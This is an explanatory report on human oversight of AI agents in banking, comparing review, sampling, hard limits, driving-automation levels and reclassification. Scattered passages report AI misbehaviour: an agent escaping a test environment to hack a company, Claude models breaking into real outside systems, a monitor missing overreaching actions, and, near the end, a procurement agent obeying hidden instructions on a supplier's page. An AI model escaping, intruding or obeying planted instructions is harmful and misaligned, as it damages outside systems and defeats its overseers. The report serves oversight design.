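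**Time pressure.** A reviewer with ten seconds can't read a customer's file, however skilled and sceptical she is. But more time may not prevent automation bias. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2025), 28 pathology experts estimated how much of a tissue sample was tumour, first alone and then with AI advice. Wrong advice led them to abandon a correct estimate in 7% of cases. Time pressure didn't make this more common, though it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. With only 28 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

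**Lack of information.** Some mistakes aren't visible on the reviewer's screen. To check an AI's draft report on the café owner, for example, she needs the record of what the bank asked him. If the software gives women slightly lower credit scores, she may never notice, because each score looks plausible by itself. To find the difference, the bank would need to compare scores for thousands of women and men.

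Firms often respond by displaying an explanation of the AI's output. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, with 457 clinicians who diagnosed patients from X-rays and records. The clinicians were right 73% of the time without AI. Advice from a deliberately biased model lowered this by 11.3 percentage points. Highlighting the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model recovered only 2.3 points, which could have been due to chance. Reviewers need evidence about whether an answer is right, separate from an explanation of how the system reached it. The Financial Stability Board's draft is more promising because it recommends logging an agent's intermediate steps and the data it used.

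### How many mistakes remain

The effect of review is easy to calculate if a bank knows three numbers. Suppose an AI system makes *N* decisions, a share *e* of them are wrong, and reviewers catch a share *d* of the errors. The number of errors left is:

*N* × *e* × (1 − *d*)

Suppose a bank's software recommends closing 10,000 alerts a month and 2% of those recommendations are wrong. Without review, the bank would wrongly close 200 alerts a month. The next table compares two kinds of review, using invented catch rates and a 140-hour working month for a full-time investigator.

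| | Hurried review | Careful review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time per alert | 2 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Share of errors caught (*d*) | 30% | 80% |
| Errors left | 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.7 = 140 | 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.2 = 40 |
| Staff time | 333 hours | 3,333 hours |
| Full-time investigators | 2.4 | 24 |
| Hours per error caught | 5.6 | 20.8 |

Careful review leaves far fewer errors than hurried review but takes ten times as long. If the bank has only 333 hours, it could carefully review the riskiest tenth of the alerts instead of hurrying through all of them. If that tenth contained 60% of the errors, investigators would catch 96 errors, compared with 60 in a hurried review of all the alerts. This works only if the bank can predict where its software goes wrong. If the riskiest tenth contained less than 37.5% of the errors, hurrying through all the alerts would catch more.

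The formula leaves out the reviewers' own mistakes. If they wrongly change a share *f* of the correct decisions, they add *N* × (1 − *e*) × *f* errors, or 98 when *f* is 1%. Hurried review would then leave 238 errors, more than the 200 with no review. The higher total may be acceptable for alerts, since wrongly keeping an alert open is much less serious than wrongly closing one. The bank might do better without review of loan decisions, where both kinds of error can be expensive.

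Reviewers can also miss a larger share of errors when better software makes fewer of them. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people searching images for hidden objects missed 7% of the objects when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. Suppose the error rate of the bank's software falls from 2% to 0.5%. If reviewers still caught 80% of the errors, only 10 would remain, but if they became bored and caught 30%, 35 would remain, hardly fewer than the 40 before the improvement.

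Most banks would struggle to put a number on *d*. They could estimate it by adding cases with known errors to the reviewers' normal work. If reviewers catch 15 out of 50, the estimate is 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 19% to 44%. The Financial Stability Board's draft recommends assessing whether overseers are effective but doesn't set a method or a minimum. Testing reviewers with known errors would produce concrete evidence of the kind Green demands, and it would cost the bank little.

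### Do regulators still want a human in the loop?

Regulators disagree about how much to rely on human approval of each action. In *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, Alexander (2026) reported in May that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board thought retaining overall accountability was more important. Breeden also had doubts about approving every action. According to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*, the UK review describes people moving from doing and directing individual tasks towards setting boundaries, granting permissions and observing outcomes.

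Legislators have been slower to give up human review of individual decisions, as the EU's rule on closing accounts and Canada's limits on automation show. The Financial Stability Board's final version falls in between, with triggers that call for human approval only in some cases.

The case for accountability is partly practical. The bank in the example would need 24 investigators to approve every closure carefully, and more with each new agent. Requiring approval can also give managers false confidence, because they may assume that a reviewer has caught the software's mistakes.

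But accountability doesn't catch mistakes by itself. Making a senior manager answer for the 200 wrongly closed alerts reduces that number only if the manager pays for better software or better review. The manager has little incentive to do so, since hardly anyone will discover the errors. Accountability works better where harm is visible and the firm can put it right afterwards, as with a wrongly refused refund. Rare decisions that do serious and lasting harm, such as closing the café owner's account, take little work to approve carefully, and the case for requiring that approval is much stronger.

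### Alternatives to approving everything

**Sampling.** The bank could check a random 500 of the 10,000 recommendations, which would take 167 hours. The sample would contain about 10 errors, of which careful reviewers would catch 8, so about 192 errors would remain that month. Sampling is therefore a poor way to protect individual customers, but it works well for estimating the error rate and finding patterns. If six of the eight errors involved payments to the same country, the bank could fix the cause. The statistical theory behind sampling is well established. The Financial Stability Board's draft recommends periodic spot checks of generative AI.

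**Approval above a threshold.** Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 payments, and the 500 largest make up 70% of the money. Reviewing those 500 carefully would take 167 hours. If errors are spread evenly and careful review catches 80% of them, this would stop 56% of the money the agent would otherwise pay wrongly (0.7 × 0.8). A random sample of the same size would stop about 4% on average. Banks have long required a second signature for large payments, but the Board's draft cites no experiment that tests the practice with AI agents. A value threshold suits errors that cost money, but it is much less suitable for money laundering alerts, because a small payment can finance terrorism.

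**Monitoring by other software.** Under the Financial Stability Board's draft, a firm and its staff remain accountable even when AI does the monitoring. Software doesn't get bored as human reviewers can, and early evidence of how well it monitors comes from *Claude Code auto mode* (2026). Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of Claude Code's requests for permission, and it built a monitor that could decide on such requests instead. In tests, the monitor wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions but missed 17% of a small set of real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted.

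If a monitor for the bank's alerts were equally good, it would leave 34 of the 200 errors. A hurried human reviewer who caught 30% of those would leave about 24. But this assumes the reviewer and the monitor make unrelated mistakes. If the reviewer noticed only errors the monitor had already caught, the bank would still have 34. Using the same language model as both agent and monitor creates a similar problem, because it may repeat its own mistakes.

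**Hard limits.** A payment system that rejects every refund above $100 works even when reviewers are inattentive. Ramasamy S, an individual who responded to the Board's consultation, proposed applying this idea to agents through "Action Authority Envelopes". An agent could act alone within limits enforced by the technology, but would need human approval to go beyond them. Any agents it created would have the same limits. A bank could then concentrate its reviewers on a few unusual actions, although a $100 limit wouldn't prevent a mistaken refund of $90.

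The evidence for hard limits comes mostly from engineering practice, and limits can fail. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to The Express Tribune. Banks therefore need to test their limits, including the off switch. Stephen T, another individual respondent, cited the Board's warning that overriding an agent's actions "can be difficult or impossible" and asked for tested ways to deactivate high-risk agents. A bank could switch off its agent on an ordinary working day, measure how long it takes to stop, and check whether staff can do the work without it.

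## Who is responsible when the system takes over from the human?

A driver who supervises a car that steers itself has much the same job as a bank employee who monitors an AI agent. Nothing goes wrong for hours, and then they have to correct a mistake at once. Engineers and legislators have spent years deciding when to stop relying on the driver, using levels of autonomy. A driving feature's level can affect who commits an offence when the car runs a red light and which crashes the manufacturer has to report.

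### Six levels and their operating conditions

US safety agencies use the scale in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard known as J3016. The examples here come from a chart by SAE (2021).

| Level | Who drives | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | The person | Automatic emergency braking |
| 1 | The person, with help on steering or speed | Adaptive cruise control |
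| 2 | The person, with help on both | Lane centring and adaptive cruise control together |
| 3 | The system, until it prompts the person to take over | Driving in traffic jams |
| 4 | The system, which never needs the person to take over | A local driverless taxi |
| 5 | The system, everywhere and in all conditions | The same as Level 4, without the limits |

According to Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions*, the levels describe features rather than whole vehicles, because a feature may be off or unavailable. Each feature also has an *operational design domain*, which is when and where its developer designed it to work, such as in motorway traffic jams or in a single neighbourhood in good weather.

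These operating conditions limit a feature's authority. A driverless taxi that serves ten streets has a lot of autonomy but little authority, while a Level 2 feature that works on almost any road has little autonomy but a lot of authority. Levels 4 and 5 differ only in their operating conditions, so moving from Level 4 to Level 5 increases a feature's authority but not its autonomy.

Carmakers don't always enforce the conditions they state. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US crashes but can only make recommendations, asked manufacturers in 2017 to stop Level 2 features from working outside the conditions they were designed for. NTSB's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems* still listed that request as open in April 2026.

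### The line between Level 2 and Level 3

Suppose a man is reading a message in slow motorway traffic while his car keeps its lane and distance, and the car hits a stationary van. If this feature is Level 2, he was driving, even though his hands and feet were idle, and he should have braked without waiting for a warning. If it is Level 3, he wasn't driving and only had to be ready to take over when the car prompted him.

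The difference lies in the role that the designers gave the human. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2016), an earlier edition of the standard, gives the example of a driver who neglects to watch the road while using cruise control but still has the role of driver. This is sensible, because otherwise drivers could escape responsibility by not paying attention. But it also means that the level does not indicate whether anyone is watching. Like the FDA's test for clinical software, the scale depends on design.

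### The UK's Automated Vehicles Act

SAE's standard isn't a law, so each country decides what legal consequences a level has. The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* replaces the six levels with one threshold, the *self-driving test*. To pass, a vehicle must have a feature that can drive it safely and legally while nobody monitors the vehicle or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". A Level 2 feature fails however well it drives, because Level 2 by definition requires the driver to supervise.

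A vehicle can pass in some places and fail in others, so the government's authorisation must specify where and in what circumstances the feature may drive, and whether somebody has to be in the car ready to take over. The vehicle must drive at least as safely as a careful and competent human driver. Both Houses of Parliament must approve a statement of safety principles before the government can authorise any vehicle.

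Every authorised vehicle must have an *authorised self-driving entity*, which has general responsibility for making sure the vehicle continues to pass the test. The entity must be of good repute, financially sound and competent, and its name appears in a public register. If the vehicle commits a traffic infraction, the government can change, suspend or withdraw the authorisation.

The person in the car is the *user-in-charge* if he could take control but isn't controlling the vehicle while the feature is on. The UK Parliament gave him immunity from prosecution for the way the vehicle drives, with some exceptions:

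| What happens | Does the immunity protect him? |
| --- | --- |
| The car runs a red light | Yes |
| He is drunk | No, because the offence concerns his condition and not the driving |
| He ignores a demand to take over, and an offence occurs after his time runs out | No, unless the car failed to deal safely with his lack of response |
| He takes over, and an offence follows from something the car did earlier | Yes, if he drives as a careful and competent driver would |
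| He tampers with the car so that it drives itself outside its authorised area | No |
| He walks away from the car after it parks illegally | No |

He would have to prove that he was the user-in-charge at the time, so the case could depend on the car's record of when the feature was on.

The rules on handing back control make more allowance for human weakness than Article 14 of the EU's AI Act does. When a car demands that the user take over, any legal user must be able to notice the demand, including users with disabilities. The manufacturer must design the car to give the user enough time, keep driving safely while they prepare, alert them again when the time is up, and cope safely if they do nothing.

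Nobody could use this immunity as of June 2026, because it applies only in authorised vehicles and the authorisation rules were not yet in force. Other parts of the Act were. Rules on tampering with self-driving equipment and software began on 1 January 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force*), and most of the permit scheme for automated passenger services followed on 15 May (Digital Policy Alert, *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93*).

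UK marketing restrictions take effect on 7 January 2027. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* says their apparent aim is to separate cars that drive themselves from cars that only assist a driver. A driver who thinks his Level 2 car drives itself has little reason to watch the road.

### What happened at Level 2

Millions of US cars already have Level 2 features, which are largely regulated under the rules for ordinary cars. The NTSB concluded that a lack of federal guidance on these features had led to safety-critical gaps, including in how manufacturers keep drivers attentive.

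They do have special crash-reporting rules, which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, introduced in 2021. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* requires a report if a Level 2 feature was on within 30 seconds of a crash that killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an airbag or struck a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian. For Levels 3 to 5, manufacturers must also report crashes in which a vehicle needed towing, and many that only damaged property. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) justifies the wider duty by the greater control these systems have.

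NHTSA expects about 3,704 Level 2 crash reports a year, which it considers consistent with the number it has been receiving. Most of these reports concern Tesla, whose Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) features were Level 2 in customers' cars. According to a count by the news site Electrek (2026), Tesla had reported 3,763 such crashes under the order by July 2026, about 85% of the industry's total. Tesla's total included 1,043 in 2025 and a record 207 in May 2026.

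The two sources are hard to reconcile. If Tesla also accounted for 85% of crashes in 2025, its 1,043 crashes would put the industry total at about 1,230, a third of NHTSA's figure. Growth explains some of the gap, since crashes at May's rate would total about 2,900 a year. Differences in counting may explain the rest.

These figures can't show whether Level 2 driving is safer than ordinary driving, because manufacturers don't have to report mileage. If one carmaker has 1,000 crashes over 5 billion miles and another has 50 over 100 million, the second has a twentieth as many crashes but two and a half times the crash rate. Electrek believes that Tesla's customers drive more assisted miles than anyone else's.

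Tesla's share may also reflect better data. A connected car can notify its maker of a crash automatically, while makers of other cars may have to wait for the owner to call. Ford had no way of learning about two crashes in San Antonio and Philadelphia that the NTSB investigated. Even a connected car can fail to report a severe crash, because the crash may destroy the equipment that sends the data, as Senator Markey's office pointed out in a June 2026 letter.

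A report doesn't establish the cause either. In one fatal Tesla crash, the driver had overridden the system, according to *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (Campbell, 2026). Manufacturers can ask NHTSA to withhold from the public the software version, the description of the crash, and whether the car was within its operating conditions. ArenaEV, a news site on electric cars, reports that 99.9% of Tesla's crash descriptions are redacted. Outsiders therefore usually can't check whether a feature was operating in the conditions it was designed for.

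### Investigations and recalls

NHTSA's investigations provide better evidence about causes. In 2024 the agency reported on 59 Autopilot crashes in which the driver had at least five seconds to react. In 19, the hazard was visible for ten seconds or more. Most drivers in the crashes it analysed neither braked nor steered to avoid the hazard, according to The Verge Today. In December 2023 Tesla had recalled every vehicle with Autopilot, and it maintained that a software update fixed the problem, according to public testimony to the Oregon Legislature.

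Two later investigations concern FSD. In October 2025, NHTSA began examining 2.88 million Teslas after 58 reports of traffic violations, such as running red lights. The reports included 14 crashes and 23 injuries, according to Reuters (2025). The other investigation concerns poor visibility. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) identifies nine incidents, one of them fatal, in which glare or something in the air affected the cameras. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system didn't detect the problem or didn't alert the driver until just before impact. Tesla estimated that a later update might have made a difference in three of the nine.

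The fatal crash happened in November 2023. Tesla reported it in June 2024 and started work on the update the next day. NHTSA opened its investigation in October 2024 and moved it to a more advanced stage in March 2026, more than two years after the death. By then the investigation covered 3.2 million vehicles, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*.

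In September 2026, *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) described two deaths in crashes where Teslas were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance on. Tesla had redacted the reasons.

### Does a supervising driver justify a lower class?

Under existing vehicle law, NHTSA could investigate Level 2 features as potentially defective equipment, and Tesla recalled every Autopilot car without any new class or licence. Drivers may also prevent many crashes, which then never appear in the data. A class with lighter rules can still produce useful evidence. When a commenter suggested dropping Level 2 from the reporting rules, NHTSA refused because the reports had informed numerous investigations.

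But these controls mostly took effect after people had crashed. The lower class also assumed that drivers would step in when needed, but in the 59 Autopilot crashes, many drivers had enough time to react and did nothing. A manufacturer can also improve a Level 2 feature until it rarely needs help, which makes drivers less attentive, but the feature stays at Level 2 as long as the driver's official role is to supervise.

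The NTSB's recommendations would keep the lower class but require more of manufacturers that use it. The NTSB wants Level 2 cars to detect drivers who keep glancing away or are looking at a phone held in front of them, record when the feature was on, and notify the manufacturer of serious crashes. It also wants speed limits based on what each system can handle. A bank regulator could similarly let an AI agent stay in a lower tier because an employee supervises it, but only if the bank regularly tests whether the employee catches errors planted in the agent's work.

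Calling the driver responsible doesn't always protect the manufacturer in court. Accardi's *3 Million Teslas Under Investigation For Dangerous Driving Using FSD* mentions a $329 million jury verdict against Tesla. An automation level that assigns driving to a person therefore doesn't settle who pays when the person and the system both fail.

### Applying the model to AI agents

Interface, a European think tank, wants whoever controls an AI agent to be liable for what it does, as with cars in the UK. Its paper *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) proposes five levels of autonomy based on how general an agent's tasks are, who decides when and how it acts, and which outside tools it can use.

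| Level | The agent | Who would be liable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1–2 | Does narrow tasks under substantial oversight | Mainly the user |
| 3 | Has more freedom, but the user is still largely in charge | Disputed within the proposal |
| 4 | Does broad tasks with limited user control | Increasingly the developer |
| 5 | Decides and acts with minimal human intervention | Mainly the developer |

In the proposal's summary, responsibility starts to shift at Level 3, but in its detailed argument, users remain liable up to that level. This discrepancy matters because many agents that ask for approval would be close to the boundary.

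"Developer" here includes everyone who builds the underlying model or the software around it. Interface would often hold them jointly responsible, so that a victim needn't work out which company caused the error. Most claims would still depend on negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care. For Level 5 agents, and some at Level 4, legislators might consider strict liability, which applies even if a company was careful.

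Interface expects that a higher standard of care for Level 5 would encourage safer design, since developers might prefer to build Level 3 or 4 agents that ask users to approve payments. But the experience with cars suggests that a developer could add an "approve" button, move its agent down a level and leave the user liable for mistakes she has little chance of noticing. To prevent this, courts would have to ask whether she could really control the agent, a question the levels were supposed to simplify.

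Cars have one task, and people broadly agree on what a careful and competent driver does. An agent with a web browser might book a flight, answer a complaint and edit a contract within an hour, and no single standard covers all three. Interface accepts that cars work in a more bounded setting. It also acknowledges that, because agents have no authorisation regime, users have no official assurance that an agent is safe and must take more care when choosing one.

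The objection is much weaker for the refund agent, which has one task and a $100 limit. But the limit is a permission, not an operating condition. It caps the cost of each mistake without making the agent any better at reading complaints. The bank could add operating conditions by testing the agent on each type of complaint separately. If the agent handled complaints about overdraft fees well but often misread those about foreign exchange fees, the bank could send the foreign exchange complaints to its staff.

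Handing control back is easier for this agent than for a car, because a refund can wait until morning, while a car that stops in a live lane may kill someone. But recognising when to hand over is just as hard. Tesla's system didn't always detect that its cameras were failing, and an agent that misunderstands a complaint may not detect its mistake either. The bank therefore needs triggers that don't depend on the agent's judgement, such as a circuit breaker on daily refunds.

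The bank's accountability is a bigger obstacle. A user-in-charge is an individual who didn't design the car and can't inspect its software, whereas a bank chooses its agent, sets the agent's permissions and profits from using it. If less control meant less liability, the bank could reduce its liability by removing the employee who approves refunds. Interface recognises this danger and wants both sides to keep some responsibility. In the UK, the FCA's rules already keep the bank responsible.

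Autonomy levels could still help divide the cost between the bank and its supplier. Interface explains that under a separate UK law from 2018, insurers compensate victims of self-driving cars first and then recover the money from whoever was responsible. A bank could likewise repay its customers at once, then claim against the supplier if a faulty update caused the loss, provided their contract didn't cap the supplier's liability too low.

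The user-in-charge's immunity may be more useful inside the bank. Like the person in the car, an employee who supervises an agent didn't build the system and can't see everything it does. The bank could promise not to discipline her for errors she had no realistic chance of catching, but still punish her for ignoring a clear warning. She would then have less reason to hide the agent's mistakes, and the bank would still owe the customer a refund.

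## How should a classification change when authority grows?

Firms and regulators usually classify an AI system before anyone uses it, but its authority often grows afterwards. A bank might raise the limit on refunds its AI agent can approve because staff are tired of approving small sums, or give the agent access to another database because it couldn't answer customers' questions. *Reclassification* means moving a system to a different risk tier after its autonomy, authority or use has changed. Someone has to decide which changes are large enough to require it.

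### Changes that can make a class out of date

Suppose a UK bank has an agent that refunds fees. Six kinds of change could make its original assessment unreliable:

| Change | Example | What the bank needs to check again |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A new tool | The agent can now edit customers' phone numbers | What kinds of harm it can do |
| A higher value limit | Its limit rises from £50 to £5,000 | How much one mistake costs |
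| A new group of people | It starts serving customers who are in debt | Who a mistake hurts, and whether the agent works as well for them |
| A removed approval | Staff stop confirming refunds to new accounts | Who would catch an error |
| A model update | The supplier replaces the language model | How often the agent is wrong |
| A link to another agent | A complaints agent starts sending it instructions | Where its instructions and errors come from |

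Removing the approval raises the agent's autonomy, while the new tool, higher limit and new customers widen its authority. The model update changes its capability, which could matter as much as any of the other changes.

A bank can also remove human approval without noticing, by replacing the approver with an automatic check such as a fraud score. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, uses the OECD's levels of autonomy and counts a person as in the loop only if they review each case. It does not count automatic thresholds or suspensions as human review, and it never counts the person harmed as the human in the loop. Under these definitions, the bank's system has no human in the loop, even if customers can complain afterwards.

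### Authority on paper and actual access

A bank can't spot a change in its agent's authority unless it knows what the agent can do now. *Frontier and agentic AI* (2026), a discussion paper from Dubai's financial regulator, the DFSA, distinguishes a system's capability, its access and its intended authority. The paper creates no new requirements, but the distinction is useful because access and intended authority often differ.

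For example, the bank's policy might let the agent refund up to £50, but the payment system might accept transfers of up to £10,000 to anyone if an engineer copied the agent's settings from an employee's account. Until someone fixes the settings, the bank should classify the agent by the £10,000 limit.

The gap can be especially wide for agents that operate a screen as a person would. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues warn in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) that such an agent could delete files or spend money on a stored credit card without setting off any alert. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic reported that a misconfiguration had connected Claude models to the internet during tests meant to be simulations, and that the models had broken into real outside systems.

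The DFSA also asks whether a firm's controls cover intended outcomes as well as permitted actions. An agent limited to £50 per refund could settle a £200 complaint by paying four refunds. Each payment is within the limit, but the result isn't what the bank intended. A limit on the total paid to each customer would prevent this.

The bank can look for such gaps by comparing its written policy with the agent's account settings, then asking the agent to attempt forbidden actions in a test. If a forbidden payment goes through, the bank should treat that as a change in authority, even though nobody changed anything that day.

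### How existing rules treat a change

Three sets of rules already deal with systems that change after approval. They come from AI law, medical devices and cars.

The EU's AI Act requires a new *conformity assessment*, the check that a system meets the high-risk requirements, when a high-risk system undergoes a *substantial modification*. This is a change, made after the system is on the market or in use, that the provider didn't plan for in its original assessment and that either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. A customer who makes such a change can become the provider and take on the provider's duties.

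*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives the example of a retailer that buys software to rank applicants for entry-level shop jobs. Its HR department starts using the software to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance and performance records, and adds a feature that analyses applicants' videos. Together these changes are likely to be a substantial modification if the original assessment didn't anticipate them.

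Smaller changes are harder to judge. The retailer might use the software for every job it advertises, retrain it on the past year's applications, or lower the score needed for the shortlist. Lowering this threshold doesn't change the code or training data, but it can change who gets an interview. Whether such changes need a new assessment depends largely on what the original one covered, which gives providers a reason to define its scope broadly.

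A bigger limitation is that the refund agent has no conformity assessment to compare it with, because refunding fees isn't on the AI Act's high-risk list. The bank could multiply the agent's refund limit by a hundred without making a substantial modification to a high-risk system. Schnurr finds a similar problem with general-purpose assistants. If a supplier gives one the ability to plan and use tools, it may begin doing high-risk work that nobody deployed it to do. The Act's rule on changes of purpose isn't well suited to this, because it depends on somebody having chosen the new purpose.

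The FDA lets medical device makers get approval for some changes in advance through a *predetermined change control plan*. Congress put these plans into law in December 2022. A plan describes the intended changes, how the maker will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks.

Suppose a company sells software that finds fractures in X-rays and wants to retrain it for new scanners. Its plan might require the retrained version to find at least 95% of the fractures in a set of images it has never seen. Only a version that meets this requirement can go on sale without a new application. The device must generally keep the same intended use, so the plan wouldn't cover a version that chooses patients' treatment.

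UN Regulation 157 covers cars that keep their lane without the driver's supervision. When countries adopted it in 2020, it allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h, which in practice limited its use to motorway traffic jams. A 2022 amendment raised the maximum to 130 km/h and permitted automated lane changes, but it didn't automatically allow cars approved for 60 km/h to go faster. A manufacturer has to declare a car's maximum speed and show that the car is safe at that speed, including that its sensors detect far enough ahead.

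| Rule | Evidence before the change | Duties after the change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU substantial modification | A new conformity assessment | Monitor the system and report serious incidents |
| FDA change control plan | An approved plan, then test results that meet its criteria | Document the change and follow the plan's steps for updating users and monitoring |
| UN Regulation 157 | Track and road tests, and an audit of the manufacturer's safety processes | Record when the system is driving, and report critical incidents |

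The UN regulation is the best model for an agent whose limit rises, because it deals with a change in authority without a change in autonomy. A lane-keeping car is at Level 3 at both 60 km/h and 130 km/h, since the driver's role is the same. But braking distance grows with the square of speed, so the car needs about 4.7 times as much road to brake at the higher speed. A regulator who looked only at the automation level would have no reason to ask for new tests.

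The FDA's method could also work for the refund agent. The bank's risk committee could agree in advance that the limit may rise to £500 if the agent makes no more than a set number of errors in a set number of checked refunds. The team running the agent would then know what it had to prove, and couldn't choose a convenient standard after seeing the results.

### Fixed dates, triggers and stages

**Reassessing at fixed dates** is easy to plan and easy for an examiner to check. It can also catch gradual changes that aren't marked by any single event. Engin and Hand give the example of a recommendation system that becomes riskier as its training data changes, without crossing a boundary that would prompt a review.

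The main weakness of periodic review is delay. If a bank reviews its agents once a year and changes happen at random times, a change waits six months for review on average, and the review may still miss it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of an auditor who inspects 8 of a firm's 20 controls and notices 80% of the faults in those 8. The chance of catching a particular fault is 32% in one audit (0.4 × 0.8), and only 69% after three annual audits.

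**Reassessing at defined triggers** is faster. The six changes in the first table could reasonably serve as the triggers. Under the OCC's framework, banks may similarly reassess a system after a material change. Autonomy certificates would need renewal for some of the same reasons.

Triggers can produce too many reviews. If the supplier updates its model every week, staff doing 52 full reviews a year will probably start approving the updates without much thought. The bank could instead match the review to the change. A model update might only require rerunning a standard set of test complaints, while a new tool would require a full assessment.

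**Authority can be granted in stages.** *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent that first advises, then shares the work with people, then carries out limited tasks under review, and finally acts within boundaries set by policy. It should advance to each stage only after demonstrating reliability. Similarly, an FCA review summarised by Regulation Tomorrow (2026) found that some firms were testing their readiness to use AI for cyber defence with targeted deployments before using it more widely.

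An agent's good performance at one stage may be weak evidence of how it will perform at the next. To be 95% confident that an agent's error rate is below 1%, a bank needs to check 299 random cases and find no errors. An agent that handles hundreds of small refunds a day will produce that many cases quickly. But if only five customers a week claim more than £500, the bank would need 60 weeks to collect 299 large claims. Small claims are a poor substitute because large ones often involve different products and more complicated disputes.

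The bank can get better evidence by testing the agent on old cases and by letting it recommend large refunds while employees still decide them. Both methods test the agent before it has the authority to decide large refunds itself, so a mistake by the agent does not by itself cause a wrong refund decision.

These policies work best together. Stages suit increases in authority that the bank chooses, and triggers suit changes that come from elsewhere, such as a supplier's update. An annual review can then catch gradual changes that the other two would miss.

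### Balancing harm against the cost of review

None of these policies determines how many of an agent's actions a person should review. Darapaneni and colleagues propose choosing the number that minimises total cost. Their formula for the expected cost per action is:

*T*(*a*) = *c* × (1 − *a*) + *h* × *a* × (1 + *βa*)

Here *a* is the share of actions that nobody reviews, *c* is the cost of reviewing one action, *h* is the expected harm from one unreviewed action, and *β* measures how much worse errors become when the actions around them are also unreviewed. For instance, an agent might misread one complaint and then use its mistaken answer as a guide to the next ten.

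The first half of the formula is the cost of review, which falls as autonomy rises. The second half is the cost of harm, which rises faster and faster. If the best value of *a* lies between 0 and 1, it is:

*a*\* = (*c* − *h*) / (2*βh*)

Suppose a review costs £5 and *β* is 1.5, the value Darapaneni and colleagues use in their illustration.

| Expected harm per unreviewed action | Share of actions to leave unreviewed |
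| --- | --- |
| £1.25 or less | 100% |
| £1.50 | 78% |
| £4 | 8% |
| £5 or more | 0% |

Darapaneni and colleagues conclude that full autonomy isn't worthwhile when errors spread in this way. But under their own formula, it is still worthwhile if the expected harm is low enough, in this case £1.25 or less.

The formula shows why a higher limit should change an agent's oversight. Suppose 1% of refunds are wrong, the bank loses the whole amount of each wrong refund, and a review costs £5. The expected harm from a £50 refund is 50p, so review isn't worth its cost, but the expected harm from a £5,000 refund is £50. On these figures the bank should review every refund of £500 or more and none of £125 or less. A single autonomy figure for the whole agent would therefore be a mistake, and Darapaneni and colleagues likewise recommend setting autonomy separately for each class of action. Where the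 law requires a person to decide, *a* has to be 0 whatever the costs.

The formula has two serious problems in practice. Nobody has measured *h* or *β* in a real deployment, as Darapaneni and colleagues acknowledge. The formula also assumes that reviewers catch every error, and experiments show that they don't. If they catch only a share *d* of errors, each reviewed action still does some harm, and the best share to leave unreviewed becomes (*c* − *dh*) / (2*βh*).

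With an expected harm of £4 and reviewers who catch 30% of errors, the answer rises from 8% to 32%, and the average cost per action rises from £4.96 to £7.20. The answer rises because poor reviews are worth paying for less often, but the agent also costs more to run at any setting. The bank would do better to improve the reviews or reduce the agent's authority than to give the agent more autonomy.

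### A refund limit that rises from £50 to £5,000

Average costs can hide a disaster, so the bank also needs to know the most it could lose before someone stops the agent:

largest loss = actions per hour × limit per action × hours to detection

Suppose the agent can pay 60 refunds an hour, and staff check the totals at the end of an eight-hour day.

| The agent's authority | Actions per hour | Limit | Hours to detection | Largest loss |
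| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refunds up to £50 | 60 | £50 | 8 | £24,000 |
| Refunds up to £5,000 | 60 | £5,000 | 8 | £2.4 million |
| The same, with totals checked every 15 minutes | 60 | £5,000 | 0.25 | £75,000 |
| Closing accounts | 60 | None | 8 | No amount, but 480 closed accounts |

Raising the limit multiplies the largest possible loss by 100. The agent's model, tools and autonomy haven't changed, so a classification based on those would stay the same. The bank would have to notice the problem within five minutes to bring the largest possible loss back to £24,000 by faster detection alone. A circuit breaker that caps the daily total at £24,000 would be more practical, since it would stop the agent after four refunds of £5,000. The bank could also require approval for each large refund, using the kind of trigger the Financial Stability Board recommends.

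The largest possible loss should be calculated from the most actions per hour that the payment system allows, not the agent's normal rate. If the agent usually pays 60 refunds an hour but the system would accept 600, the largest possible loss is £24 million.

An example from Darapaneni and colleagues shows why detection time matters even when the limit on each order is low. A manufacturer lets an agent reorder supplies worth up to 50,000 rupees at a time. One supplier's web page contains hidden instructions to ignore a rival's quotes. The agent follows them and places 40 orders at 20% above the market price before the monthly review. The manufacturer overpays by at most about 8,300 rupees per order, but by up to about 333,000 in total. An employee who misread the page would probably have placed one bad order.

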